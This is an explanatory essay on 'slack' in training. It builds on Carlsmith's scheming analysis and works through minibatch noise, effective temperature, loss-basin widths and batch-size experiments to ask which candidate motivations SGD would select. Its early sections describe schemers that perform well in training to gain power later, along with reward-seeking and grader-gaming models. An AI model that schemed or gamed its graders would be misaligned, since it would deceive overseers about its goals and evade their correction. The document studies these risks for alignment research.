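# Training slack: comparing loss differences between candidate motivations with optimization noise

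## What slack in training means and why it needs a measure

Slack is how far training lets a model fall short of the highest reward or lowest loss available to it. It matters mostly to people who try to forecast which goals an AI system will acquire. They often argue that if a system with goal A would do slightly better in training than a system with goal B, training will probably produce A. Whether that follows depends on how sensitive training is to slight differences. Joe Carlsmith set out the idea of slack in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)* (2023) and admitted there that he could not define it precisely.

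### How training works

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, together with a rule that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training changes the parameters to improve a score. In pretraining, the first stage for a language model, the model predicts the next fragment of a very large body of text. The score is a loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the fragment that actually came next, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model writes whole responses, and a grader, such as a set of software tests or a second model, gives each one a number called the reward. Training aims to raise this number. Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely for the feedback signal that drives the updates in either stage.

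For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes a new gradient, and repeats. If θ stands for the parameters and g for the gradient, one update replaces θ with θ − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Calculating g over all the data at every step would take far too much compute, so training estimates it from a small random sample, the minibatch, which makes each update partly random. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. In reinforcement learning, the minibatch consists of the model's own recent responses, and the update makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

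Motives affect training only through what the model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two well-known cases in which a model scored well for the wrong reason. A game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. A pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. More capable systems could score well for a wider range of reasons. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that three systems could behave identically in training and very differently once in use: one that wants reward for its own sake, one that wants long-run power and treats reward as a means to it, and one with a patchwork of narrow drives tuned to the training tasks. A candidate motivation is a goal or disposition, like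 these, that would explain good training performance.

Two candidate motivations probably rarely have exactly the same average loss. One will usually waste a little effort on something that earns nothing, or mishandle some unusual input, so its average loss will be slightly higher. The loss gap is the difference between their average losses on the training data, or between their average rewards in reinforcement learning. Slack concerns what training does when this gap is small.

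### Low slack and high slack

Carlsmith distinguishes low-slack from high-slack training. When slack is low, the fact that a type of model would earn less reward than it could is a strong reason not to expect that model. When slack is high, the same fact is only weak evidence against it, and forecasts are less certain because models with mediocre scores remain possible. He compares low slack to a financial company that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, so the remaining staff think about little except profit, or what their supervisors take to be profit. He compares high slack to a firm where people drink martinis at lunch, pursue their own projects, and only need to bring in some money now and then.

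His example from machine learning is a model trained to help scientists, which might acquire a general curiosity that usually helps with the science but sometimes distracts the model from its task. Under low slack, training penalizes these distractions, and curiosity probably gives way to something that tracks the reward more closely, but under high slack the curiosity may well survive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly counts a shortfall in reward against a motivation without ruling the motivation out.

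"I don't have a great way of making it much more precise," Carlsmith wrote of slack, adding that thinking in these terms might turn out to mislead. Pretraining seemed to him, naively, to have less slack than reinforcement learning, and he guessed that developers could perhaps reduce slack by training longer and on more data. He leaned towards wanting less slack, because that gives more confidence about what sort of model comes out. Some people hope that a model will turn out honest even though its human raters sometimes reward flattering or misleading answers. That hope depends on slack, and Carlsmith suspected it was wishful, because a model with room to deviate from the rewarded behaviour could deviate in any direction.

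*We need to RL less*, a more recent essay, seems to contradict Carlsmith's guess about reinforcement learning. It blames too much reinforcement learning for current models' habit of gaming their graders, and argues that this training has left "no slack" for the models' richer values. The two claims may not conflict, because training practice has changed. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, reinforcement learning now uses at least as much computing power as pretraining. But neither Carlsmith nor the essay quantifies slack, so we can't check whether their claims conflict or which of them describes a given training run.

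### A tenth of a percent

Carlsmith most needed a measure of slack when he discussed schemers, AI systems that perform well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. His full report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), put the chance of getting a schemer at about 25 percent if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that is somewhat better than human level and aware of its own situation. Two of the arguments behind that estimate push it in opposite directions, and he tried to quantify both.

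The speed argument against schemers is that a schemer has to reason from "I want this long-term thing" to "so I should do well in training" before it starts the task. Carlsmith imagines a network of 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and supposes that this reasoning takes at least ten of them. Ten steps in 10,000 is 0.1 percent of the computation, which a model that didn't need this reasoning could have used to earn reward.

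The simplicity argument for expecting scheming is that almost any long-term goal can motivate it, so training might find one that takes very few parameters to encode. To estimate the possible saving, Carlsmith takes a model with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1 percent of them, ten billion, store concepts as complex as "honesty". If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each uses at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001 percent of the model. He thought even this estimate of the saving was too high, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to pass for honest, and so saves only the parameters that turn the concept into a goal. Suppose that takes only an address in a catalogue of concepts. A catalogue of 2⁵⁰ entries needs 50-bit addresses, so at one parameter per bit the saving is 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model.

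So the disadvantage is 0.1 percent of one resource, and the advantage is at most 0.0001 percent of another. Carlsmith concluded that the disadvantage probably outweighs the advantage, called the calculation "very initial and hazy", and invited others to do better.

Later work supports one of his inputs, the guess of ten thousand sequential steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculated upper limits on the number of sequential steps between one written token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 models. The limits were 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which counts steps slightly differently, found no open-source model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and little growth in depth in recent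 years.

The other input, the ten steps, is much less certain. In both of these papers a step is a single operation, typically on two numbers, such as an addition. By the approximate formula that Sheffield and colleagues give, one layer of a standard model with a width of 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens contains about 82 such steps. Ten additions are too few to work out the advantages of scheming. If each of Carlsmith's ten steps took a whole layer, the detour would use 1 percent of the depth of his imagined network, and 10 percent of a network with 100 layers. Carlsmith also mentions reasons why 0.1 percent may be too high. A network can do other useful work in parallel with the detour, and a model with some form of memory need not decide afresh on every input. The figure could easily be ten times too high or too low.

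The main difficulty would remain even if we got it right. Carlsmith remarks that differences of this size could "easily be in the noise" compared with factors such as how much scratch space the model has for its reasoning or how early its developers stop training. If they are, he adds, a forecast would rest on prior beliefs, for instance those based on a count of the possible models of each kind.

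A given share of computation can also produce different loss gaps on different tasks. A model may have computation to spare on an easy task, so losing a thousandth of it would not reduce reward, but the same reduction might lower reward on a task at the edge of the model's ability. Carlsmith also leaves open two ways that speed or simplicity could matter. Either might help a model earn more reward, or SGD might favour fast or simple solutions regardless of the reward they earn. A measure based only on reward would capture only the first effect.

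### Gold coins and gold cupcakes

Even very strict training may not give a model the right goal, as Carlsmith's gold-coin example shows. Suppose a model is rewarded for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things in its training environments. A model whose goal is gold coins and a model whose goal is gold things of any kind then behave alike and get the same reward on every input. Because the difference in reward is exactly zero, the rewards cannot favor one model over the other, however strict or long the training is. Low slack does work against a model that sometimes chases red things or delays collecting its coins, because such a model collects fewer coins.

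The same problem arises in more realistic settings. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a model learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that are all accurate. It might learn to predict which code is correct or what the human engineer would say. Both are optimal on the training data, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues note that models that seek their grader's approval can be indistinguishable from well-intentioned ones while the grader is watching.

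More varied data separates such candidates. If a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin and only coins are rewarded, the gold-seeking model earns less reward than the coin-seeking one. The difference may be tiny. If one training episode in a thousand contains a cupcake, and on that episode the coin-seeker earns 1 while the gold-seeker earns 0, their average rewards differ by 0.001. The amount of slack matters only once such a gap exists. If the gap is small, more training might be enough to select the intended goal, but if it is zero, more training on the same data won't help.

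### What a usable definition has to supply

A definition of slack needs a unit. Carlsmith had to compare a percentage of computation with a percentage of parameters, with no way to convert one into the other. The same unit must measure both the difference between two candidates and how large that difference must be to affect training.

Slack also has to be measured between a named pair of candidate motivations. The same run may have little slack for one pair and a lot for another. For example, a coding model that skips the tests loses reward constantly, while one with a faint preference for long-term influence may lose almost none. Saying only that a run "has high slack" averages over comparisons that have little to do with each other.

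The gap between motivations can change during training, so a gap measured early in a run may be a poor guide to the gap at the end. *Physics of RL* gives a toy model in which each response either reasons about how to get reward or relies on skills specific to the task. Each style has its own average reward and its own speed of improvement, so a style that starts with lower reward can catch up before the other has taken over.

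Finally, the definition should make a prediction that an experiment could show to be wrong. Given a measured gap and a measured amount of slack, it should predict which candidate wins, or in what share of repeated runs. *Physics of RL* recommends testing its own quantities in small, purpose-built models before looking for them in the largest training runs, and the same advice applies to slack.

A numerical example makes the proposals easier to compare. Suppose a model in reinforcement learning has two candidate motivations, one averaging a reward of 0.601 per response and the other 0.600. Rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 across responses, roughly what pass-or-fail tasks give when the model passes about 60 percent of them. Each update uses 1,024 responses, so the model passes about one more task per update, on average, with the better motivation. Is that enough for training to favour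 it?

Three measures of slack can help answer this question. The first compares the loss gap with minibatch noise, the random variation that comes from computing each update on a small sample, and treats the gap as too small to matter when the noise is much larger. The second compares basin volumes, the shares of parameter space that behave nearly like each candidate, on the theory that training may end up in a much larger region even if its loss is slightly worse. The third counts effective updates, those whose data distinguish the two candidates, and weights each by how strongly it shifts influence from one candidate to the other. The figures in the example are enough to begin the noise comparison, but not to determine how much of parameter space each candidate occupies, or whether the difference of 0.001 comes from a small advantage on every task or from one task in a thousand where the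 two candidates behave completely differently.

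## The loss gap compared with minibatch noise

The simplest way to judge whether a gap is too small to matter is to compare it with the random variation in a single batch. In the running example, rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over 1,024 responses has a standard error of 0.5/√1024, or about 0.0156. The gap of 0.001 is about 0.064 standard errors. If we scored each finished model on its own batch of 1,024 responses, the better one would score higher about 52 percent of the time. By this measure the gap looks negligible, and training seems to select only weakly against the slightly worse motivation.

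### What the per-batch ratio leaves out

Training has only one set of parameters at a time, and each update follows the local gradient, so the candidates never compete directly. If the better candidate is far away in parameter space and the first steps towards it would lower the reward, the gradient points away from it, and a larger batch only makes the gradient point away more reliably. Conversely, a weak push in the same direction at every update can move the model a long way, even when noise dominates each individual update.

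The ratio also depends on which variation goes into the standard error. Much of the 0.5 standard deviation may come from some tasks being harder than others, which affects both candidates equally. Suppose the whole gap comes from one task in a thousand, as in the gold-cupcake example. The difference between the two candidates on the same task then has a standard deviation of only about 0.032, so its average over 1,024 tasks has a standard error of about 0.001. The ratio of the gap to the standard error is now about one, sixteen times the earlier figure, with the same batch size and average rewards. The relevant noise is the noise in the updates along the direction that separates the two candidates.

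### The gradient noise scale

The usual measure of noise in an update comes from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. Every example in a batch has its own gradient. Let G be the average gradient over all the data, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the per-example gradients, which records how much each component varies and how the components vary together. The sum of the variances is the trace of this matrix, tr(Σ). The gradient noise scale is

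tr(Σ) / |G|²

where |G| is the length of the average gradient. With a batch of S examples, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient, as a fraction of |G|², is the noise scale divided by S. So when the batch size equals the noise scale, signal and noise are the same size. McCandlish and colleagues wanted to predict the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stop saving training steps in proportion, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within an order of magnitude or so.

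This number can mislead us about slack because it adds up all directions. McCandlish and colleagues warn that different components of the gradient can have very different noise scales. Suppose a model can change in only two directions, one that improves general skill and one that shifts it from one motivation to the other. The average gradient is 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second, with a per-example variance of 1,000 along each. The overall noise scale is then about 2,000, but the noise scale along the second direction alone is 10 million. A batch of 20,000 examples would give a good estimate of the gradient as a whole, but its estimate along the motivation direction would be almost pure noise.

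The noise scale is also strictly local. A developer can use it to estimate how much the next step is likely to help, but not to predict where a long run will end up.

### Drift and diffusion

In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017), Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues tried to answer that longer-run question with a method from physics. They treated the parameters as a particle that drifts downhill on the loss while receiving random pushes.

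The drift in one update is −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is now the exact gradient of the loss L over all the data. (In reinforcement learning, L can stand for minus the average reward.) The kick comes from minibatch noise, which Jastrzębski and colleagues assume is equally strong in every direction. If each component of a single example's gradient has variance σ², the average over a batch of S examples has variance σ²/S, and multiplying by the learning rate gives a kick of variance η²σ²/S.

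Now imagine a great many copies of the run, each with its own random batches, and let P(θ) be the density of copies around the parameter values θ. Drift carries copies downhill. Diffusion carries them from crowded regions to sparse ones, at a rate proportional to ∇P, the slope of the density. At equilibrium the two flows cancel everywhere:

ηgP + (η²σ²/2S)∇P = 0

Dividing by ηP, and using the fact that g is the slope of L, gives a slope for log P of −2S/(ησ²) times the slope of L. The density is therefore

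P(θ) ∝ exp(−2S·L(θ)/(ησ²)) = exp(−L(θ)/T), where T = ησ²/(2S)

This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with T as the effective temperature. T rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. It has the same units as the loss, so it can serve as the common unit that slack lacked. For example, a loss gap can be five times T or a hundredth of T.

To compare two candidates, suppose each sits at the bottom of its own valley in the loss, at θ_A and θ_B. The chance of finding the model in valley A is the total density over that valley. Near the bottom, the loss has the shape of a bowl:

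L(θ) ≈ L_A + ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH_A(θ − θ_A)

Here L_A is the loss at the bottom and H_A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Along a principal direction of the bowl with curvature λ, the copies form a bell curve of width √(T/λ). Multiplying the widths over all directions gives a volume proportional to 1/√(det H_A), because the determinant of the Hessian is the product of its curvatures. The odds of ending in A over B are then

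√(det H_B / det H_A) · exp(2S(L_B − L_A)/(ησ²))

The square root rewards the flatter valley and the exponential rewards the deeper one.

The 2 in the exponent is easy to lose, but it can be checked with a single parameter x and loss ½ax², a case that *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also works through. One update multiplies x by (1 − ηa) and adds noise of variance η²σ²/S. Once the variance v of x has settled, v = (1 − ηa)²v + η²σ²/S, which for small ηa gives v ≈ ησ²/(2Sa), or T/a. The Boltzmann distribution for this loss has exactly that variance. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) derives the same exponent with a different proof, which treats SGD's steps as discrete instead of approximating them with continuous motion. The theorem covers small learning rates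 and gives the odds only to leading order, so it confirms the exponential but not the width factor.

Jastrzębski and colleagues later rearrange the formula to find how much noise makes a flatter valley more likely despite its higher loss, but the threshold they print for η/S is four times too low. The correct condition is that T must exceed the loss gap divided by half the logarithm of the ratio of determinants.

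### A worked example

If candidate A's loss is lower by 0.001, T is 0.0001, and the valleys are equally wide, the odds in favour of A are e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. Small differences in width across many directions can cancel this advantage. If B's valley is 2 percent flatter than A's in each of 1,000 directions, the width factor is the square root of 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, about e^(−10.1), and the odds fall to about 0.9 to 1.

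The width factor doesn't depend on temperature but the loss factor does, so a modest change in T can reverse the result:

| Effective temperature T | Odds of A over B, equal widths | Odds of A over B, B flatter by 2% in 1,000 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 to 1 | 1 to 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 to 1 | 1 to 9,000 |
| 0.0001 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 0.00005 | 490 million to 1 | 20,000 to 1 |

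If the gap is exactly zero, as it is for the two models that collect gold coins in training, the exponential equals 1 at every temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't help, and the comparison depends only on the widths.

The example also shows that calling a gap small because the noise is larger can be misleading. At equilibrium each direction adds T/2 to the average loss, whatever its curvature. With 1,000 directions at T = 0.0001, the loss is on average 0.05 above the valley floor and fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The gap is smaller than this fluctuation and only a fiftieth of the average excess, but if the valleys are equally wide, it still determines the outcome almost every time.

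A difference in flatness cancels a loss gap when the average fractional difference in curvature equals the gap divided by this excess above the floor. Here that is 0.001/0.05, or 2 percent. This calculation doesn't require knowing σ² or the number of directions separately. A developer can estimate the excess by lowering the learning rate and seeing how far the loss drops.

None of this settles the running example, because its figures don't determine T. With 1,024 responses per update, T = 0.0001 requires ησ² to be about 0.2. The rewards' standard deviation of 0.5 doesn't give us σ², which describes the gradients those rewards produce, and the two can differ greatly.

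### Temperature and the noise scale move in opposite directions

Effective temperature and the gradient noise scale both describe noise, but McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises when the temperature falls, so a high noise scale goes with less slack. While training a small language model and an image classifier that read house numbers, they briefly cut the temperature sixteenfold by changing the learning rate, the batch size or both. The noise scale rose sixteenfold each time and returned roughly to its old value when they restored the settings.

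A model at a lower temperature sits lower in its loss valley, where the average gradient G is smaller but the variation between examples is about the same. The noise scale divides that variation by |G|², so it rises as the gradient shrinks. A high noise scale late in a run may therefore just mean that the temperature has fallen and that small loss gaps now matter more.

### Noise that differs between directions

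Jastrzębski and colleagues call their assumption of equal noise in all directions unrealistic, citing measurements in which gradient noise was highly uneven. A later version of their theory assumes that the covariance of the per-example gradients equals the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.

Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, tested that replacement, which implies that the Hessian and the covariance have equal traces. They trained a 56-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at nine combinations of batch size and learning rate, with five runs of each. The Hessian's trace was between 2.4 and 11.8 times the covariance's. Because this ratio varied between settings, multiplying by a single constant can't correct the assumption. Comparing traces doesn't show how the noise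 is spread over directions, so the result is evidence against the replacement but doesn't test equal noise. It does mean that the noise in the formula can't be calculated by substituting the curvature.

Uneven noise can change which candidate is favoured. Azizian and colleagues prove that, in the long run, SGD spends most of its time where a certain "energy" is lowest. With equal Gaussian noise, the energy is proportional to the loss. With other kinds of noise it may not be, so SGD may spend most of its time in a valley that doesn't have the lowest loss. They also analyse a pattern from earlier experiments, in which the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the loss. Their bound on the energy then depends on the logarithm of the loss, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 changes the bound as much as a rise from 1 to 2. This implies that a model can settle into a slightly worse behaviour because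 its updates are less noisy there. In reinforcement learning, this could favour a motivation that produces steady rewards over one whose rewards are slightly higher on average but less predictable.

The equal-noise model may still be good enough for rough work. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) uses it to derive laws like those of an ideal gas for networks whose output doesn't change when all their weights are multiplied by the same factor, and reports that the key predictions also hold in experiments with real networks. But those predictions concern the overall spread of the weights. The choice between two candidates depends on the noise along one particular direction, and the average over all directions may be a bad estimate of it.

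### How long equilibrium takes

The two-valley formula describes a run long enough to have crossed between the valleys many times. To cross, the model needs a series of updates in which noise happens to push it uphill against the gradient. With equal noise, the analysis by Azizian and colleagues implies that a climb of height h has a probability of roughly exp(−h/T). Ignoring the constant factor, a run of 10,000 updates will typically get over barriers of up to about nine times T. At T = 0.0001, that is a rise in loss of 0.0009. A barrier of 0.01 would take roughly e¹⁰⁰ attempts, more than any run will make.

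A temperature low enough for a loss gap of 0.001 to strongly favor one candidate is also low enough to make quite small barriers impassable. If such a barrier lies between the candidates, the model will stay in whichever valley it entered first. The starting point, the order of the data and the early, hotter part of training will then influence the outcome more than the final loss gap does.

The experiments by Jastrzębski and colleagues are stronger evidence for the role of temperature than for equilibrium. They trained a four-layer network on images of clothing with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size led to flatter solutions. Multiplying both settings by the same factor barely changed the course of training until the factor became too large.

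But in another experiment they compared a constant learning rate with schedules that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate or the batch size. The largest curvature at the end of training was about 19 with the constant rate and between 9 and 11 with the cyclic schedules. They attribute the difference to the higher noise during the cycles, because the runs they compared ended at the same noise level. If the runs had reached equilibrium, the earlier noise would not have affected the final curvature. None of these experiments tested the odds directly, which would require counting how often training reached each of two known solutions.

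### Temperatures measured in real networks

Because σ² is so hard to determine, it is useful to measure temperature without it. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) did this in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, using a definition from thermodynamics. They trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million updates, each at a different fixed learning rate. Once training had settled, they recorded the average loss and the entropy of the weights, which measures how widely the weights wander. Both were higher at higher learning rates. The temperature is the change in loss divided by the change in entropy between neighbouring learning rates. If SGD behaves like a system at equilibrium, this ratio should exist over a wide range of learning rates and rise steadily with them.

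It did in a network with 8 channels, which was too small to fit every training image. The temperature stayed positive and fell smoothly as the learning rate fell. A network with 64 channels, large enough to classify all the training images correctly, behaved the same way at learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. At lower rates, its loss and entropy kept falling without levelling off, and the temperature declined towards zero.

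Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain the difference with a toy model in which SGD moves a point on a sphere. Each training example is satisfied along one great circle, a circle that cuts the sphere in half as the equator does. Any two great circles cross, so with two examples some point satisfies both. Each example's gradient is zero there, so the point stays put whichever example SGD draws next. Three great circles generally don't all cross at one point, so with three examples the best point is a compromise. The average gradient there is zero but the individual gradients aren't, so SGD keeps moving the point. Minibatch noise in a network likewise dies away if the network can satisfy every example and otherwise persists.

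The results were slightly less clear for the 64-channel network than for the toy example. The network's per-example gradients shrank more slowly than its average gradient, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues couldn't tell whether the noise would eventually vanish or level off. With fewer training images, the two shrank at more similar rates. The study also used plain SGD at a single batch size, and its entropy estimate is approximate.

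The learning rate and batch size alone don't fix the temperature, because σ² can collapse as the model fits its data. The kind of training therefore matters too. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say that many large foundation models can't memorise their data, so pretraining should keep a positive temperature. Fine-tuning a big model on a small dataset is closer to the 64-channel case.

Training can still leave slack between candidate motivations at a temperature of zero. The model settles at the bottom of its current loss basin and can't leave it. If two candidates both fit every training example perfectly, the loss gap between them is zero, and the noise that could have moved the model from one to the other is gone. The outcome then depends entirely on the path the model took during training.

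### One long valley

Several groups of researchers have described the loss landscape of language models as steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest. *Through the River* (2025) compares it with a winding ravine that has a river along its floor. Training bounces quickly between the walls while it moves slowly downstream. This picture may suit language models better than two bowls with a ridge between them. If so, two candidate motivations might be two stretches of the same river, with no barrier between them.

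Liu and colleagues analyse this case with a loss of c(y) + ½a(y)x², where y is the position along the river, c(y) is the height of the river bed, x is the distance up the wall and a(y) is the steepness of the walls. Noise keeps x bouncing with a variance of T/a(y), which adds an average push along the river towards places where the walls are less steep. They call it an entropic force. Adding it to the ordinary pull downhill, the model drifts so as to lower

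c(y) + (T/2) log a(y)

The same tradeoff between loss and width appears in the two-valley formula, where it sets the odds of a jump between valleys. On a river it instead sets the direction of a steady drift, and given enough updates the model can arrive without a chance climb out of a valley. The noise measure's validity therefore doesn't depend on the assumption of separate valleys.

Liu and colleagues also tested the theory on a real language model, GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters. They held the learning rate at 0.0006 for most of the run and then lowered it to various final values. Over the higher final values, the validation loss followed a straight line:

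loss ≈ 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate

The theory predicts the straight line if learning rate acts as temperature. At a learning rate of 0.0006, noise accounts for 0.066 of the loss. The slope and a measurement of the gradient noise give an estimate of about 5 million directions, or 4 percent of the parameters, that behave like valley walls.

By the rule from the worked example, a loss gap of 0.001 in this model would offset an average difference of 0.001/0.066, or about 1.5 percent, in the steepness of the walls around two candidates across those 5 million directions. The loss gap would outweigh any smaller difference. No one has measured this difference for a pair of motivations.

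Liu and colleagues looked for the entropic force itself. They trained with three different learning rates, ended each run at the same final rate, and compared losses after the same total movement, measured as the sum of the learning rates. The loss curves nearly coincided, but smaller rates gave slightly lower losses, which suggests that the valley narrows a little downstream and that noise slightly hinders progress. The runs were short, and Liu and colleagues expect the effect could grow later in training as the valley walls steepen.

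Language models are also rarely trained with plain SGD. GPT-2 small was trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each component of the gradient. For a simplified relative of Adam, the theory gives a temperature proportional to the noise's standard deviation instead of its variance. Quadrupling the batch size would then halve the temperature, whereas under plain SGD the temperature would fall to a quarter. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, raises the temperature. In the theory that McCandlish and colleagues use, a common momentum setting of 0.9 has the same effect as a learning rate ten times higher.

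### Lowering the learning rate late in training

Developers commonly keep the learning rate high for most of pretraining and cut it near the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the loss improves much faster as soon as the cut begins. In the river picture, which *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) also describes, the high rate moves the model quickly downstream but also throws it up the valley walls. Cutting the rate lets the model settle to the valley floor, where its progress downstream shows up in the loss.

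The same cut in the learning rate should reduce slack, because temperature falls with the learning rate while the loss gap between two candidates stays the same. In GPT-2 small, lowering the final rate from 0.0006 to 0.0001 would shrink the loss due to noise from 0.066 to about 0.011 on the fitted line. A gap of 0.001 could then outweigh an average difference in steepness of 9 percent instead of 1.5 percent. A motivation that survived the high-temperature phase because its valley was wide could lose its advantage late in training.

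Whether the model moves from the worse candidate to the better one depends on what separates them. If there is a barrier, lowering the learning rate makes crossings rarer and fixes the model where it is. Even without a barrier, the model needs time to move. Along a direction of curvature a, plain SGD with learning rate η takes about 1/(ηa) updates to settle, or 10,000 updates for a curvature of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001. The direction between two candidates with nearly equal losses may well be much flatter, which would make the move slower. Liu and colleagues saw a related effect when they confined the learning rate cut to the last 1,000 updates. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 and was higher at smaller final rates, because the rate had dropped too fast for the model to adjust.

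A tenfold cut in the learning rate thus lowers the temperature tenfold but also makes each step towards the better candidate ten times smaller. Under plain SGD, a batch ten times larger lowers the temperature by the same amount without shrinking the steps, but uses ten times as much data per update. Jastrzębski and colleagues found the two kinds of schedule nearly interchangeable when they compared runs by the amount of data processed. The theory predicts this because, for a given amount of data, the larger batch allows only a tenth as many steps.

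## Noise measured in language-model training

The two-valley formula assumes that minibatch noise can change where training ends up. Noise might instead only slow training along the path it would have taken without noise. In that case, a loss gap far smaller than the noise could still determine which motivation the model learns, given enough updates. Experiments that vary the batch size can help distinguish these possibilities.

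### One pass or many

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared batch sizes in single-pass training, where the model sees each example once, and in multi-pass training, where it goes over a smaller dataset repeatedly. They trained one image classifier on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with five million images, another on the photograph collection ImageNet, and GPT-2 small on C4, a large body of web text. The multi-pass runs used 50,000 images from CIFAR-5m, 128,000 from ImageNet and about 100 million tokens from C4. ImageNet is too small for a true single-pass run, so they imitated one with ten passes over randomly altered copies of its images.

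Losses were compared after the same number of updates, with no adjustment for the smaller amount of data that small batches used. In the multi-pass runs, small batches started out behind large ones but ended at a lower loss. In the single-pass runs, large batches had the lower loss throughout. Very large batches also did worse in more recent work on repeated data, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), where language models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters tended to do best at a batch size near 64 and worse with very small or very large batches.

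Noise can improve the final model when the data repeats, as in the classic experiments on flat minima. Large language models mostly see their pretraining data once, and Vyas and colleagues found no such benefit in that setting.

### Raising the batch size mid-run

Large batches could give a lower loss than small ones in single-pass training for two reasons. They might lead the model to a better region that small-batch runs never reach, which Vyas and colleagues call a "fork in the road". Or both kinds of run might follow the path that gradient descent would take without noise, with the small-batch run fluctuating around it at a higher loss. They call this the "golden path" hypothesis.

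To test it, they trained GPT-2 small with a batch size of 64, then raised the batch size to 512 after 60 percent of the run without changing the learning rate. If the small-batch run had followed a different path, its loss should have continued much as before. Instead, the loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained at 512 from the start, shifted somewhat later in time. In the CIFAR-5m classifier, the curves matched without a shift. When they cut the batch size mid-run, the loss jumped up to the small-batch curve.

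The drop also occurs at a larger scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, saw it in models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. In one run they raised the batch size three times, from 640 to 2,560, and after each increase the loss quickly joined the curve for the new size. Their theory splits the excess loss after training time t into two parts:

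excess loss ≈ t⁻ˢ + ησ²/B

The first term is the loss from what the model has yet to learn, and s is larger for easier tasks. The second is the loss added by noise at learning rate η and batch size B. Both terms omit constant factors. Raising B shrinks the second term, and the effect of the earlier, noisier updates fades as training continues. But the theory describes a form of linear regression, where the loss has only one valley. It explains why the loss should catch up if there is no fork, but it can't show that language models have no fork.

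Two models can also have the same loss but make different predictions. Vyas and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities that pairs of models gave to each possible answer, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. They measured the average distance between a model that had switched from small to large batches and a large-batch model at the same loss. This distance was almost the same as that between two large-batch models that started from different random parameters. A model still training on small batches was further from the large-batch model.

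If noise only adds scatter around a fixed path, the gap in the running example grows relative to the noise as updates accumulate. The gap is only 0.064 standard errors in a single update, but a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates, while independent noise grows with the square root of that number. The gap would be about two standard errors after 1,000 updates and more than six after 10,000. This assumes that the push keeps the same direction and size, which real training doesn't guarantee.

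### What an average distance can hide

The comparison of predictions uses the distance between runs from two random starts as its baseline, and that baseline could include a difference in motivation. Suppose half of all large-batch runs learn motivation A and half learn B. If switched runs also split evenly, they will be as far from the large-batch runs, on average, as those runs are from one another. The golden path would then pass the test even though each run's motivation depended on chance.

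The average could also miss a difference that matters. If two models disagree completely on one input in a thousand, that disagreement adds at most 0.001 to the average distance. A model that pursues gold coins and one that pursues gold things of any kind would have a distance of zero on test data resembling their training data.

Studies of repeated runs suggest that both kinds of masking are possible. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, reports that language modelling is largely stable when the starting parameters and the data order change. Some individual skills vary more between runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that performance on some tasks splits into two clusters across random seeds, because a model tends either to have the skill or to lack it. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention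 Patterns* (2026) reports sudden, random gains of this kind in Pythia language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

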